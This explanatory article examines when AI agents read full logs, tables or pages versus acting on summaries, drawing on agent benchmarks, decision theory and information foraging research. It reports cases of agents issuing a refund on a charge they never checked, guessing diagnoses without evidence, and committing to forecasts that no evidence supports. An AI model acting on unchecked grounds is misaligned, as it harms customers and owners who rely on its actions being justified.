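# How AI agents choose between summaries and full evidence before they act

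## What does it mean to act on a summary and leave the evidence unread?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads what they return until it submits a result. Agents repair software, trace faults in data systems, search the web and handle refunds. In most of this work, an agent has several sources on the same problem. Some are short, such as a dashboard figure, an error message or a search snippet, while others are long, such as the table used to calculate the figure, the log that records the error or the page the snippet came from. An agent that reads only the short sources saves time and money and may still get the answer right, but it may also act without reading the one source that contains the answer.

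### A wrong figure on a dashboard

DataTrace (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) is a benchmark (a set of test problems with known answers) for agents that diagnose faults in databases. In an example from the paper, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million, but the correct figure is $127 million. No test has failed and no program has raised an error.

The dashboard's daily figure comes from a chain of tables. An exchange-rate table supplies the rates that convert each payment into dollars in the payments table. The payments table feeds a revenue table, which feeds the daily figure. The defect is in the exchange-rate table, where an effective date is off by one day. The table therefore supplies the previous day's rates, and every later step runs correctly but uses wrong numbers.

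Two agents look into the discrepancy. One inspects the exchange rates and the payments, follows the links between the tables, and identifies the exchange-rate table as the source. The other reads the dashboard figure and a build log (the record a program leaves when it rebuilds the tables) and guesses the same table. DataTrace credits the first agent's diagnosis and flags the second's as a guess, because it grades the evidence an agent inspected separately from the answer. The example also contains two false leads, a side view of the payments data and a ticket that blames the dashboard's own query, which is at the wrong end of the chain.

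A correct final answer does not show that the agent read the evidence. The agent could have guessed the right table name from the wording of the complaint or from the faults that are common in such systems.

The wrong revenue figure is the symptom, and the defective exchange-rate table that produced it is the root cause. Kwok and colleagues distinguish explicit failures, such as a raised error or a failing test, from silent drift, in which a value is wrong and nothing reports it. The dashboard is a case of silent drift, so the agent has no error text showing the cause and has to trace it through the tables.

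An artifact is any single source the agent can open. DataTrace has thirteen kinds, including tables, tests, documentation, incident reports, logs and query plans (a database's outline of how it will run a query). The agent opens an artifact by making a tool call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to sample some rows from a table, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. The scaffold, which some authors call a harness, is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt and the tools and determines what the model sees. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and the scaffold together. The trajectory is the ordered record of each action in one run and its result.

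A full record is an original log, trace, report or page. A summary is a shorter text used in place of a full record, and it omits some of the record's contents. The dashboard figure is an extreme case because it reduces a day of payments to one number.

A wrong diagnosis does little harm until someone acts on it, but many agents act on their diagnoses themselves. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, count an action as supported only if the agent established the facts for that particular action beforehand. In their example, a customer has paid twice and the agent has to refund the duplicate charge, C2. It should first look up C2, confirm that it is a duplicate, check that the rules allow a refund and read the amount. Suppose it instead looks up another charge, C1, sees $49.99 and refunds that amount on C2. The amount happens to be right, the refund goes through and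 the accounts balance, but the refund is unsupported because the agent read nothing about C2 before issuing it.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies cognitive science's distinction between pragmatic and epistemic actions to AI agents. A pragmatic action moves the task forward, and an epistemic action improves the basis for a later choice. Twisting one face of a Rubik's Cube is pragmatic, while turning the whole cube over to see the other side is epistemic, since it leaves the puzzle unchanged. Similarly, issuing the refund is pragmatic, and looking up the charge is epistemic.

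### Four situations that look alike

When an agent acts without good evidence, at least four different things may have happened, and the answer it submits does not reveal which.

An agent may leave evidence unread because the evidence doesn't exist or because the agent can't reach it. Liu and colleagues mention ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where an agent can find out whether an unknown material conducts electricity by building a circuit and watching what happens. Until the agent runs that test, the evidence doesn't exist. In other cases, somebody has withheld the evidence. In one experiment, Kwok and colleagues deliberately hid the build and test logs from the agents but left the incident reports open to them. An agent in this position isn't negligent for leaving the logs unread, but it can still go wrong by acting anyway. Lin and colleagues expect an agent to stop if a necessary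 condition remains unresolved after a proper investigation.

The central case is an agent that has the evidence available and never opens it. In one DataTrace run, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, named the right type of fault but placed it in the wrong table. It did not open an incident report in the workspace that contained the words "the link to account is not populated". The unread source need not be long, since an incident report may run to only a few lines. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, has separate entries in its list of failures for an agent that never searches, an agent that searches but does not find the right file, and an agent that has the right file in its search results but does not open it. Only in the last case is it certain that the agent was shown the source and did not open it.

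An agent may also open the evidence and then fail to act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. In one run, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025 with downloadable weights, opened the help text of a command-line program. The help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but the agent went on without calling it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) describes a plainer case, in which an agent ran a replay that printed a requirement violation but made no edit to fix it in any of four submissions.

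Ignoring evidence after reading it is the behavior closest to leaving it unopened. In the planted solution case, the agent read the help text but ignored it, and so never opened the solution. The run counts as ignoring evidence if we look at the help text, and as leaving evidence unopened if we look at the solution.

Finally, the agent may read and use the evidence but misinterpret it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) follows a coding agent that tries to move into a project's folder at its second step. The command fails and prints nothing. The agent has read everything the command returned, but it takes the empty output to mean success and starts to build a website in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble comes at step 23, when the version-control program Git reports that the folder is not a repository.

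Some of these categories are easier to tell apart than others. A trajectory shows whether the agent opened an artifact but not what the model relied on, so it is hard to distinguish evidence that an agent ignored from evidence that it weighed badly. In another DataTrace test, agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, inspected a rule that order numbers must be unique. The tool's reply showed that the database was not enforcing the rule and that one row broke it, but the agents blamed tables further downstream. That could count as ignoring the evidence or misjudging it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for faults in cloud systems, puts both in one class, which covers useful evidence that the agent retrieved and then misread or gave too little weight. It can also be unclear whether evidence was out of reach or left unopened. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) includes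 among its failures an agent that gets an error or an empty result from a query and gives up on that whole source of evidence. The evidence was out of reach for one call, but the agent then left it unopened for the rest of the run.

The two failures also need different fixes. Better reasoning might help an agent that misreads a log, but not one that hasn't opened it, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model can reason only from what it has observed.

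### Where the summaries come from

An agent often gets a summary from a tool or the scaffold without choosing to, and sometimes makes one unintentionally.

Test results are a good example of the last. Test programs can print thousands of lines, so coding agents shorten the output with `tail` or `head`, which keep only the last or first lines. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a failure of this method in agents running Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models. The agents followed an outdated instruction to run tests from a path that no longer existed. The test program found no tests and exited with an error. But a shell by default reports the status of the last command in a chain, which here was `tail`. Because `tail` had worked, the agents received a success status even though no tests had run. Some of the Haiku runs also discarded the error message.

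In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, the scaffold filters the test output when an agent's first attempt fails. It removes colour codes, repeated messages and the test program's internal lines, then shortens the rest to 3,000 characters before the agent sees any of it. The designers reasonably argue that thousands of raw lines waste space and bury the failure that matters. Still, the agent sees only the filtered output in that prompt.

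General-purpose tools also shorten what they return. Anthropic's *Tools reference*, as of September 2026, gives the limits for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. If a command succeeds with more than about 30,000 characters of output, the agent gets a short preview and the path of a file that holds the output, up to a size limit. The agent can open that file, so the middle of a long log is unopened evidence if the agent doesn't read it. If a command fails with more than about 10,000 characters, the agent gets an excerpt from the beginning and the end, and no path. The middle is then withheld evidence unless the agent runs the command again and saves the output, even though an agent is more likely to need it after a failure.

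In *OpenResearcher* (2026), a search returns a title, an address and a short excerpt for each result, and the agent needs a separate call to open the page. The excerpt may be uninformative. In *CORE*'s (2026) settings for one research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, each excerpt is the opening of the retrieved passage, up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so it omits any fact that appears only later in the passage.

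Opening a page may then produce another summary. The same agent's "visit" tool gives the document to a second model, which returns the evidence it found and a summary, "not the raw document text". Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages works similarly. A small, fast model answers a question about the page, and the agent usually receives only the answer. Anthropic describes this as "lossy by design" and warns that if the answer says the page doesn't mention something, the question may not have covered it. A trajectory can therefore record a visit to a page whose text the agent never saw.

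A fourth source of summaries is other agents. A main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, which works separately and sends back a report. In Claude Code, the main agent sees the report but not the tool calls behind it. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent might use tens of thousands of tokens or more and return a report of often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Such a report can leave out where a claim came from, hide a disagreement or drop a detail the reader needs. If the main agent realises that something is missing, it can ask for the source.

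The last kind of summary is the agent's own notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job exceeds it. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and starts again from the summary. In Claude Code, it also keeps the five files it used most recently. Another remedy is to have the agent keep notes in a file and reread them later. Anthropic also offers a method that deletes old tool results but keeps a record of each call, so an agent can see that it once read a log but no longer has the contents. Whoever writes a summary has to decide what to keep before knowing what will matter, and Anthropic concedes that heavy compaction can lose details that turn out to be important.

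Summaries also differ in their source. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) distinguishes between summaries written from the record and summaries written from earlier summaries. Running summaries, a common design in which the agent folds each new stretch of work into its existing summary, are the second kind. After the first round, the agent is summarizing its own summary and no longer reads the original logs.

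## When is opening the full record worth the cost?

An agent that opens every log, trace and report will read many that don't affect what it does, but one that opens none will sometimes repair the wrong table or refund the wrong charge. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, treats reading as spending money and time for a chance to make a better choice.

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, showed how to price such a purchase in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. His example was a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. He worked out how much the company should be willing to pay to learn the lowest rival bid before making its own. Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, describes Howard's measure as the difference between what one can gain by acting with the knowledge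 and what one can gain by acting without it. As a formula:

value of information = E_s[ max_a E(U | a, s) ] − max_a E(U | a)

Here a is an action, U is the worth of the outcome, s is what the source turns out to contain, and E is an average weighted by probability. The term after the minus sign is the worth of the best action on present evidence. To calculate the term before it, the agent finds the best action for each thing the source might contain and averages the worth of those actions. It has to do this before reading, so it relies on guesses about the contents. The agent should read the source if the value exceeds the cost of reading.

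A source has value only if something it might contain would change what the agent does. Sheridan contrasts this value with information in Claude Shannon's sense, the reduction in uncertainty that a message brings, and concludes that the two are independent. For example, a long log can resolve many uncertainties and still be worth nothing to an agent that would make the same repair anyway.

### A repair with two possible causes

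Suppose that, based on a summary of a failed job, there is a 0.7 chance that cause A is responsible and a 0.3 chance that cause B is. A correct repair is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth −50. Repairing A immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, while repairing B has an expected value of −5.

There is also an unopened log, which points to the right cause 90% of the time. An agent that reads the log and follows it can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. That is 30 more than it can expect without the log, so it should read the log if the cost is below 30. If the log points to B, the chance of B rises from 0.3 to about 0.79, and the agent should switch to B.

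Now suppose that, after reading the summary, the agent puts the chance that A is the cause at 0.95. Repairing A without opening the log is then worth 92.5. Even if the log pointed to B, A would still be the more likely cause, because the chance that A is responsible and the log is wrong is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, while the chance that B is responsible and the log is right is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The agent would repair A whatever the log contained, so opening it would add no value.

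| Chance of A after the summary | Worth of acting now | Worth with the log, used well | Value of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 85 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 85 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 0 |

Whether skipping a log was a mistake therefore depends on what the agent had reason to believe, what the log might have contained, and how much effort it would have taken to read.

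Reading the log is also worth more when a wrong repair does more harm, especially if the agent can decline to act. Keep the chance of A at 0.95, but let a wrong repair be worth −500 and allow the agent to leave the fault to a person, which is worth 0. Repairing A without reading the log is now worth 70. Reading the log first is worth 83, because the agent can repair A if the log points to A and hand the fault over if it points to B. The log therefore adds 13, whereas before it added nothing. An agent thus has more reason to check before deleting a table than before restarting a job.

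The calculation's weak point is the agent's starting probability. Suppose the summary justifies a probability of only 0.7, but the agent assumes 0.95. With the original payoffs, it skips the log because it expects 92.5, but it gets 55 on average. Reading the log would have given it an average of 85, less the cost of reading. The agent also has to estimate how reliable the log is before opening it, often from only a title or a snippet, cues that researchers call information scent.

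### Why a summary cannot beat its record

The formula gives the value of one source at a time. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision. His "experiment" is anything whose result depends, perhaps partly by chance, on the true state of the world, so a log counts as one. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker with the first can match any expected losses attainable with the second.

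Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as useful as another for any decision whenever someone with the first result could use it to produce a stand-in for the second. The procedure may include random draws, but it cannot use any further knowledge of the true state. Summarizing a record is such a procedure. An ideal decision-maker with the record could always write the summary and do whatever a reader of the summary would do, so the record offers every option that the summary offers, and perhaps some better ones.

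In 1951 Blackwell proved the converse only for problems with two possible states of the world. Other statisticians extended it to experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction. The converse matters when an agent has to choose between, say, a build log and an incident report. If the agent could not reconstruct either one from the other, neither is better for every decision, so the choice depends on the problem.

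A summary can still be as good as its record. Blackwell also showed that a short list of numbers, one for each possible state, can replace the result of any experiment without loss. Each number gives the relative strength of the result's support for that state. In the repair example, a single number comparing A with B could replace the whole log. But whoever wrote that summary would have to know that A and B were the causes in question and weigh the evidence for them correctly. A tool that keeps only the last lines of a test run, or the opening of a web page, doesn't identify the possible causes or weigh the evidence for them.

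The result also applies only to summaries made from the record alone. An engineer who writes an incident report after reading the log and talking to colleagues may add facts that the log lacks, which can make the report more useful than the log.

According to a related theorem, a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits I. J. Good with the best-known proof, from 1967. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the argument in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

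### Where real agents depart from the theory

Reading always has some downside for an AI agent. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Scores Are Not Decisions* that unnecessary tools can take up space in the context window, cause delays, add fees, and increase exposure to errors and privacy breaches. These problems add up over repeated turns.

The theorems assume that the agent keeps its existing evidence when it adds more. But an agent whose context window is nearly full may have to compress earlier evidence to make room for a long log. Blackwell's result doesn't guarantee that this exchange is an improvement.

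The theorems also assume an ideal reader. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that further observations never lower an agent's expected value, but only for an agent that takes the best action given what it has retrieved. According to *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026), the guarantee fails for readers who don't always choose the best action given their beliefs, because better data can push them towards beliefs that lead them to act badly. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), a reader who overreacts to evidence can also end up worse off than with none, because they give up a good first choice too readily.

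This happens in the repair example when the summary leaves a 0.95 chance of A. An agent that then acts on the log alone gets 85 on average, 7.5 less than if it had never opened the log. It does worse because it gives the log too much weight against what it already knew, although the log is no less accurate than before.

Long input can also distract a model from what matters. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) cites experiments by Shi and colleagues (2023) and Yang and colleagues (2025) in which irrelevant context made language models less accurate, whereas an ideal reader would have ignored it without losing accuracy.

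### Deciding how many sources to use

An agent with several sources available must decide whether to start searching and when to stop. The classic treatment is Martin Weitzman's 1979 paper *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In its model, a searcher can open closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize and a cost to open, but keeps only the best prize found. Weitzman gives each box a reservation value, which is the value of the prize already in hand at which opening the box would just break even. The searcher opens the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

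Evidence is harder to handle because two logs that are useless separately may be decisive together. Feng and colleagues study a version of this problem with tools instead of logs. For each customer request, a language model scores the available lookup tools by how necessary they seem, and a separate program decides how many of the top-ranked tools to choose. The payoff is 1 if the chosen set contains every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise, minus the cost of the tools multiplied by λ, which sets how heavily cost counts.

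If there is only one more tool to consider, the program should add it when the expected gain divided by the tool's cost is at least λ. Feng and colleagues show why a high relevance score isn't enough, using an example that treats each tool's score as its value, independent of the other tools. One tool has a score of 0.8 and a cost of 4, while another has a score of 0.5 and a cost of 1. With λ at 0.3, subtracting λ times the cost from the score gives −0.4 for the first tool and 0.2 for the second, so the agent should have only the second.

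A search that looks only one step ahead can also stop too early. If a task needs two more tools, adding just one of them doesn't help. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to compare stopping now with the best result available anywhere further down the list.

The main test used 67 tasks from τ-bench Retail, a customer-service benchmark with seven lookup tools. With equal tool costs and λ at 0.12, the classifier chose 4.34 tools on average and achieved a mean payoff of 0.400. Using the best fixed number of tools for every task achieved 0.300, and a perfect stopping rule would have achieved 0.513. On 28 airline tasks, however, a simple cut-off on score divided by cost did slightly better than the classifier, though the sample was too small to be conclusive.

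Those figures come from calculations on stored rankings. Feng and colleagues also ran a live agent on the retail tasks, using Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model. It succeeded on 67% of tasks with an average of 4.4 tools and on 58% with all seven. The difference was not statistically significant, so the test does not establish whether the smaller set helps or hurts. Removing a necessary tool clearly did harm, as the agent succeeded on 67% of tasks with exactly the required tools but only 24% with one of them missing.

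Feng and colleagues assigned the tool costs rather than measuring them in a working system. A larger limitation is that the classifier fixes the set of tools before any tool runs. An agent reading a log, by contrast, can stop if it finds the answer in the first few lines, or continue if it finds a reference to another table. The experiment shows that a program outside the model can reduce tool costs, but not that the model itself can stop at the right point.

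There is some evidence that even leading models don't reliably carry out the cheapest plan as tasks grow more complex or tool costs change. Feng and colleagues cite this result from CostBench, a 2025 benchmark.

### When more evidence only looks useful

An agent can also stop looking because what it has found looks like enough evidence. Aggarwal tested twelve models available by mid-2026, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions that no available evidence could settle. Each model played an analyst whose client asked whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later. The model could give a probability, search the web for information up to the day of the question, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer with a probability as a commitment.

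The models committed to an answer in 6.5% of cases when given only the question, 14.8% when given the current price and one earlier price, and 54.0% when given a full panel of genuine market indicators, such as moving averages and trading volume. But the panel did not make the forecasts good. The committed answers scored 0.281 on a standard measure of forecasting error, worse than the 0.250 that answering "50%" every time would have scored.

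Aggarwal then used 24 events to test whether the content of the panel mattered. The models committed in 24.5% of cases with a short block of market data and in 37.6% with a full genuine panel. They committed almost as often, in 36.8% of cases, when Aggarwal replaced every figure on the full panel with values from other dates, adjusted to agree with one another.

Individual models differed widely from the averages. The full panel's additional effect came mainly from three Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, committed 4.2% of the time with the short block and 62.5% with the full genuine panel. Four models never committed, although one of those mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read, and three committed nearly every time whatever they saw. The result therefore applies to particular models and not to language models in general.

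The scoring is also strict. Aggarwal counts an answer of "52%" as a commitment, even though it is barely different from 50%. If only answers at least 15 points away from 50% count, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the commitments were forecasts within 15 points of 50%, which in Aggarwal's view the models should have declined to give.

When told to judge first whether the question was knowable, the models classed it as unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and the commitment rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered the rate only to 47.6%. The models had no trouble reading the panel, since their answers were almost perfect when it could settle the question, such as whether an indicator was above a given number.

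Aggarwal's main questions differ from a fault whose cause is recorded in an unread log, because no other source could have answered them. When there is a log to read, a detailed dashboard could have the same effect as the market panel, making an agent more willing to act without improving its chance of being right. The agent would then undervalue the log.

AgentAbstain (2026), a benchmark that Aggarwal describes, is closer to ordinary agent work. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and leave the other alone. The best of 17 models handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. AgentAbstain also reports that skill at solving tasks had little to do with knowing when not to act, so an agent that is better at making repairs is not necessarily better at judging when it has grounds to make one.

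A model that skips a necessary lookup may already carry a usable internal signal that it needs one, and fail to act on it. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool. Given one case that needed a tool and one that did not, the probes ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, much more often than the model's own written reasoning did.

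## What does research on information foraging predict about which source gets opened?

An agent using the value-of-information formula has to estimate what a source contains before opening it. Information foraging theory describes how people make such estimates and how they divide their time among sources. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, researchers at Xerox in Palo Alto, adapted it from biological theories of how animals find food.

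Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, compare searching a collection to a wolf hunting prey, and filtering incoming messages to a spider waiting at its web. Animals adapt to gain energy quickly, and people who need information should similarly adapt to gain it quickly. The theory's central quantity is therefore a rate:

rate of gain = value of the information gained / (time spent searching + time spent reading)

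As in decision theory, the value depends on the task. Pirolli and Card work out the best behavior for a given setting, which researchers can then compare with real behavior. They don't assume that people calculate the rate or maximize it.

In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) present three kinds of model. Scent models describe how people judge a source from the outside, patch models describe how long they stay in it, and diet models describe which kinds of source they pursue at all.

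### Scent

A cue is something a searcher can see before opening a source, such as a file name, a link or a snippet. Scent is the searcher's estimate, based on the cues, of how likely the source is to lead to what they want. Cues are in the environment, but scent exists only in the searcher's head (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013, *How Programmers Debug, Revisited*).

The source a searcher opens can therefore differ from the best one. Austin Henley, who has studied how programmers forage, explains that the best source has the highest ratio of value to effort, but searchers choose by the ratio of expected value to expected effort. Suppose a log is worth 8 and takes 2 steps to read, while a dashboard is worth 3 and takes 1 step. The log is the better choice, at 4 per step against 3. But if the log has an uninformative name and the searcher expects it to be worth only 2, its expected ratio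 is 1, and the searcher opens the dashboard.

Scent is especially unreliable when a cause is far from its symptom. In the DataTrace example, a searcher who looks for table names that resemble the complaint would start with the revenue table instead of the defective exchange-rate table.

### Patches

Useful information, like food, tends to be clustered. A patch is a cluster, such as a log, a folder or a website. A searcher who stays in a patch usually finds less and less, and at some point would do better to move on.

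The biologist Eric Charnov worked out when to leave in 1976. According to his marginal value theorem, a forager gains most in the long run by leaving each patch when its current rate of gain has fallen to the average rate across all patches, with travel time included. McLaughlin, in lecture notes on population biology, writes the rate for one kind of patch as

R(t) = F(t) / (t + τ)

where F(t) is the food gained after time t in the patch and τ is the travel time to reach it.

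Suppose an agent has many similar logs to read. In each log, the first chunk yields 5 useful findings, the second 3 and the third 1, and each chunk takes one step to read.

| Chunks read | Total findings | Findings per step if the log takes 2 steps to reach | Findings per step if it takes 8 steps to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| 2 | 8 | 8/4 = 2.00 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
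| 3 | 9 | 9/5 = 1.80 | 9/11 = 0.82 |

If each log takes 2 steps to reach, the agent should leave after two chunks, because the third would yield 1 finding in a step and the agent can average 2 by moving on. If each log takes 8 steps, the agent should read all three chunks, because 1 finding per step is better than the average of 0.82. An agent should therefore read less of each source when the next one is easier to reach.

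The order of a source's contents also affects how long readers spend on it. Pirolli and Card analyzed a program called Scatter/Gather, which sorted documents into clusters and listed the titles in each cluster in no useful order. Readers found relevant titles at a steady rate, so they had no reason to stop partway through a cluster. If the program listed the most relevant titles first, readers would gain information faster overall and should spend less time in each cluster.

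Charnov's rule depends on the average rate in the habitat, which a forager may not know. Eliassen (2009) concludes that an animal needs either learning or inborn expectations to know this rate. An agent starting work on an unfamiliar database has a similar problem, since it doesn't know how informative the other logs are.

The rule also assumes that gains diminish. Pirolli and Card suspected that they do in most tasks, partly because relevant documents repeat one another. But a fault's cause may appear in a single line near the end of a log. If an agent took 2 steps to reach the log and 1 to read each chunk, and the three chunks yielded 5, 1 and 9 findings, it would average 1.5 findings per step by leaving after the second chunk and 3 by reading all three.

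### Diet

The diet model describes which kinds of source a searcher should pursue on finding them. A source's profitability is its expected gain divided by the time it takes to read. Pirolli and Card's rule is to rank the kinds by profitability, start with the best, and add a lower-ranked kind only if its profitability is at least the average rate of gain from all the better ones.

Suppose an incident report is worth 6 and takes 2 steps to read, while a raw trace is worth 4 and takes 4 steps. Their profitabilities are 3 and 1 per step. If the agent finds a report after every 2 steps of searching, reading only reports yields 6/4 = 1.5 per step. This is more than the 1 per step from reading a trace, so the agent should ignore the traces. If it finds a report only after every 10 steps of searching, reading only reports yields 6/12 = 0.5 per step, so it should read the traces as well.

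The decision doesn't depend on how common the traces are. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which doesn't become worth reading just because there is more of it. Under the same rule, a searcher should either always take a given kind of source or always leave it.

An agent that never opens raw traces could therefore be following a sensible policy if short reports are plentiful and usually good enough. But because the policy is based on how useful traces are on average, the agent will also skip the unusual trace that contains the answer, unless it has some sign that this trace is different.

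### What programmers open when they debug

Debugging is a good test of the theory here because programmers trace symptoms to causes through many files they can't read in full. In *Using Information Scent to Model the Dynamic Foraging Behavior of Programmers*, Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues (2008) recorded 12 professional programmers at IBM working on a news-reading program with 193 class files, each defining one component of the program. The programmers worked on a bug report about garbled characters in headlines and a request for a feature to remove old news items.

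The researchers built a model called PFIS to predict where the programmers would go. It treats the code as a network of places connected by links that a programmer can follow in one click. It scores each link by how closely the words around it match the words in the bug report, converts the scores into probabilities, and simulates programmers moving through the network.

The table shows how well several predictors matched an individual programmer's visits to the files. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

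| Predictor | Garbled headlines | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity alone | 0.204 | 0.171 |
| Links alone | 0.221 | 0.185 |
| PFIS, which combines words and links | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| The other programmers' visits combined | 0.328 | 0.212 |

These correlations are all low, but the programmers also differed considerably from one another. PFIS predicted a programmer's visits better than a single colleague's visits did on average, and came fairly close to the accuracy of the other programmers' combined choices. For the missing feature, however, combining scent with links predicted visits no better than using either alone.

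PFIS also predicted which moves between files the programmers would make, selecting only 3% of the 37,056 possible moves. These included 42 of the 61 moves that programmers made more than once while working on the headlines, but only 33 of the 103 for the missing feature. Links alone correlated with the moves about as well as PFIS did, so scent alone doesn't explain the predictions' accuracy.

In the 2013 study, Lawrance and colleagues analyzed earlier recordings of ten IBM programmers working on the same two reports, so the study is not an independent replication. The recordings included video, screen captures, action logs and the programmers' spoken thoughts. The programmers talked about scent roughly four times as often as they stated hypotheses about the fault or its repair. One searched for the relevant code, came across a function name and said, "GetTitle, there we go!" The programmers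 also often failed to find what they were looking for and followed a more interesting cue instead.

The same study compared PFIS with a model that scored each possible destination by its full text. The comparison matters here because a searcher can judge an unopened source only by its cues. PFIS ranked the programmers' actual next destination an average of 22 places higher than the full-text model did on the headlines task, but 15 places lower on the missing-feature task. Lawrance and colleagues suggest that different kinds of task may need different versions of the model.

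Even where PFIS worked well, its predictions were coarse. For the headlines, a shortlist of 200 out of 1,000 places would have had about a 90% chance of including the programmer's next destination.

Scent can be inaccurate. *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* (Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues, 2016) compared what developers expected from each move with what they got. More than half of the moves produced less value than expected, and nearly 40% took more effort than expected. Experienced people often misjudge a source from its cues, even in a field where clear naming is part of the job.

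The task also affects what people open. In *To fix or to learn?*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2015) asked half of 11 participants to fix a bug and the other half to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The two groups searched in different kinds of patches for different kinds of information. In *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets*, nine professional developers spent half their time foraging, and 58% of that foraging fell into distinct dietary patterns, most of which earlier research had not discussed.

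A searcher's goal can also change during the search. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* (2010) introduced a version of PFIS that allows for this and tested it on seven months of programmers' everyday work. An agent's goal similarly changes when a log entry leads it from one table to another.

### Does the theory apply to language models?

None of these experiments studied how a language model chooses its sources, and some parts of the theory probably apply better than others. The scent model should carry over most easily, because any searcher that can't see inside a source has to rely on cues. The patch and diet models also assume that the searcher is sensitive to time and effort. People and animals get tired and run out of time, whereas these constraints affect a model's choices only through its training, its instructions and the limits that the scaffold imposes. In CostBench,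 leading models didn't reliably find the cheapest plan, which is a reason to doubt that agents follow Charnov's rule without help.

In *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) question whether the theory still describes people who get their information from AI. They argue that a web search gives people several patches, or pages, to compare, while a chat is "one long patch" that grows with every reply. The user sees a single answer and doesn't know what else was available, so they can't judge what they are giving up by accepting it. The paper is a thought experiment, and its hypotheses have not yet been tested.

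Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that people who use generative AI now produce information by prompting more than they gather it from sources other people created.

Both papers are about people. A tool-using agent's situation is different because its files, tables and search results are separate sources with names and boundaries, much like the code in the debugging studies. The objection applies better to an agent that has only a subagent's report.

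Engineers have also taken design ideas from foraging. In *SCOUT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explores very long texts to answer questions about them. It can search for particular words, skim, or read a passage closely. It lists the facts it has established, each with a pointer to its source passage, and checks the list for gaps. When it finds no more gaps, it answers from the list alone. In tests with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, SCOUT matched leading models that read the whole text, using as little as an eighth of the tokens.

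That result supports selective reading but doesn't test foraging theory. SCOUT stops when it judges it has enough to answer, whereas Charnov's forager leaves when it could do better elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test whether the agent's choices followed scent or responded to travel costs.

The connection to information foraging is even looser in *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (Mostafa and Saha, 2026). Their web agent keeps a list of dead ends, which they compare to a forager remembering a patch with a weak scent. They derive three predictions from human browsing: the text the agent carries should barely grow from step to step, the agent should remember failures to avoid repeating them, and a small control should usually be a better target than the large label beside it. All three concern the design of their own system, not which source an agent will open.

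Mostafa and Saha report a success rate of 89.47% on 66 tasks. No whole number of successes out of 66 gives that rate, since 59 would be 89.39% and 60 would be 90.91%.

### Removing the snippet from a search result

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing scent in language models. Its system, Sieve, shows an agent up to five result cards for each search. Each card gives a page's title, its section headings and a snippet of at most 25 words, and the agent can then fetch a section by name. A program makes the snippet from the passage that shares the most words with the search query. PFIS estimated scent similarly, by comparing the words around a link with those in the bug report.

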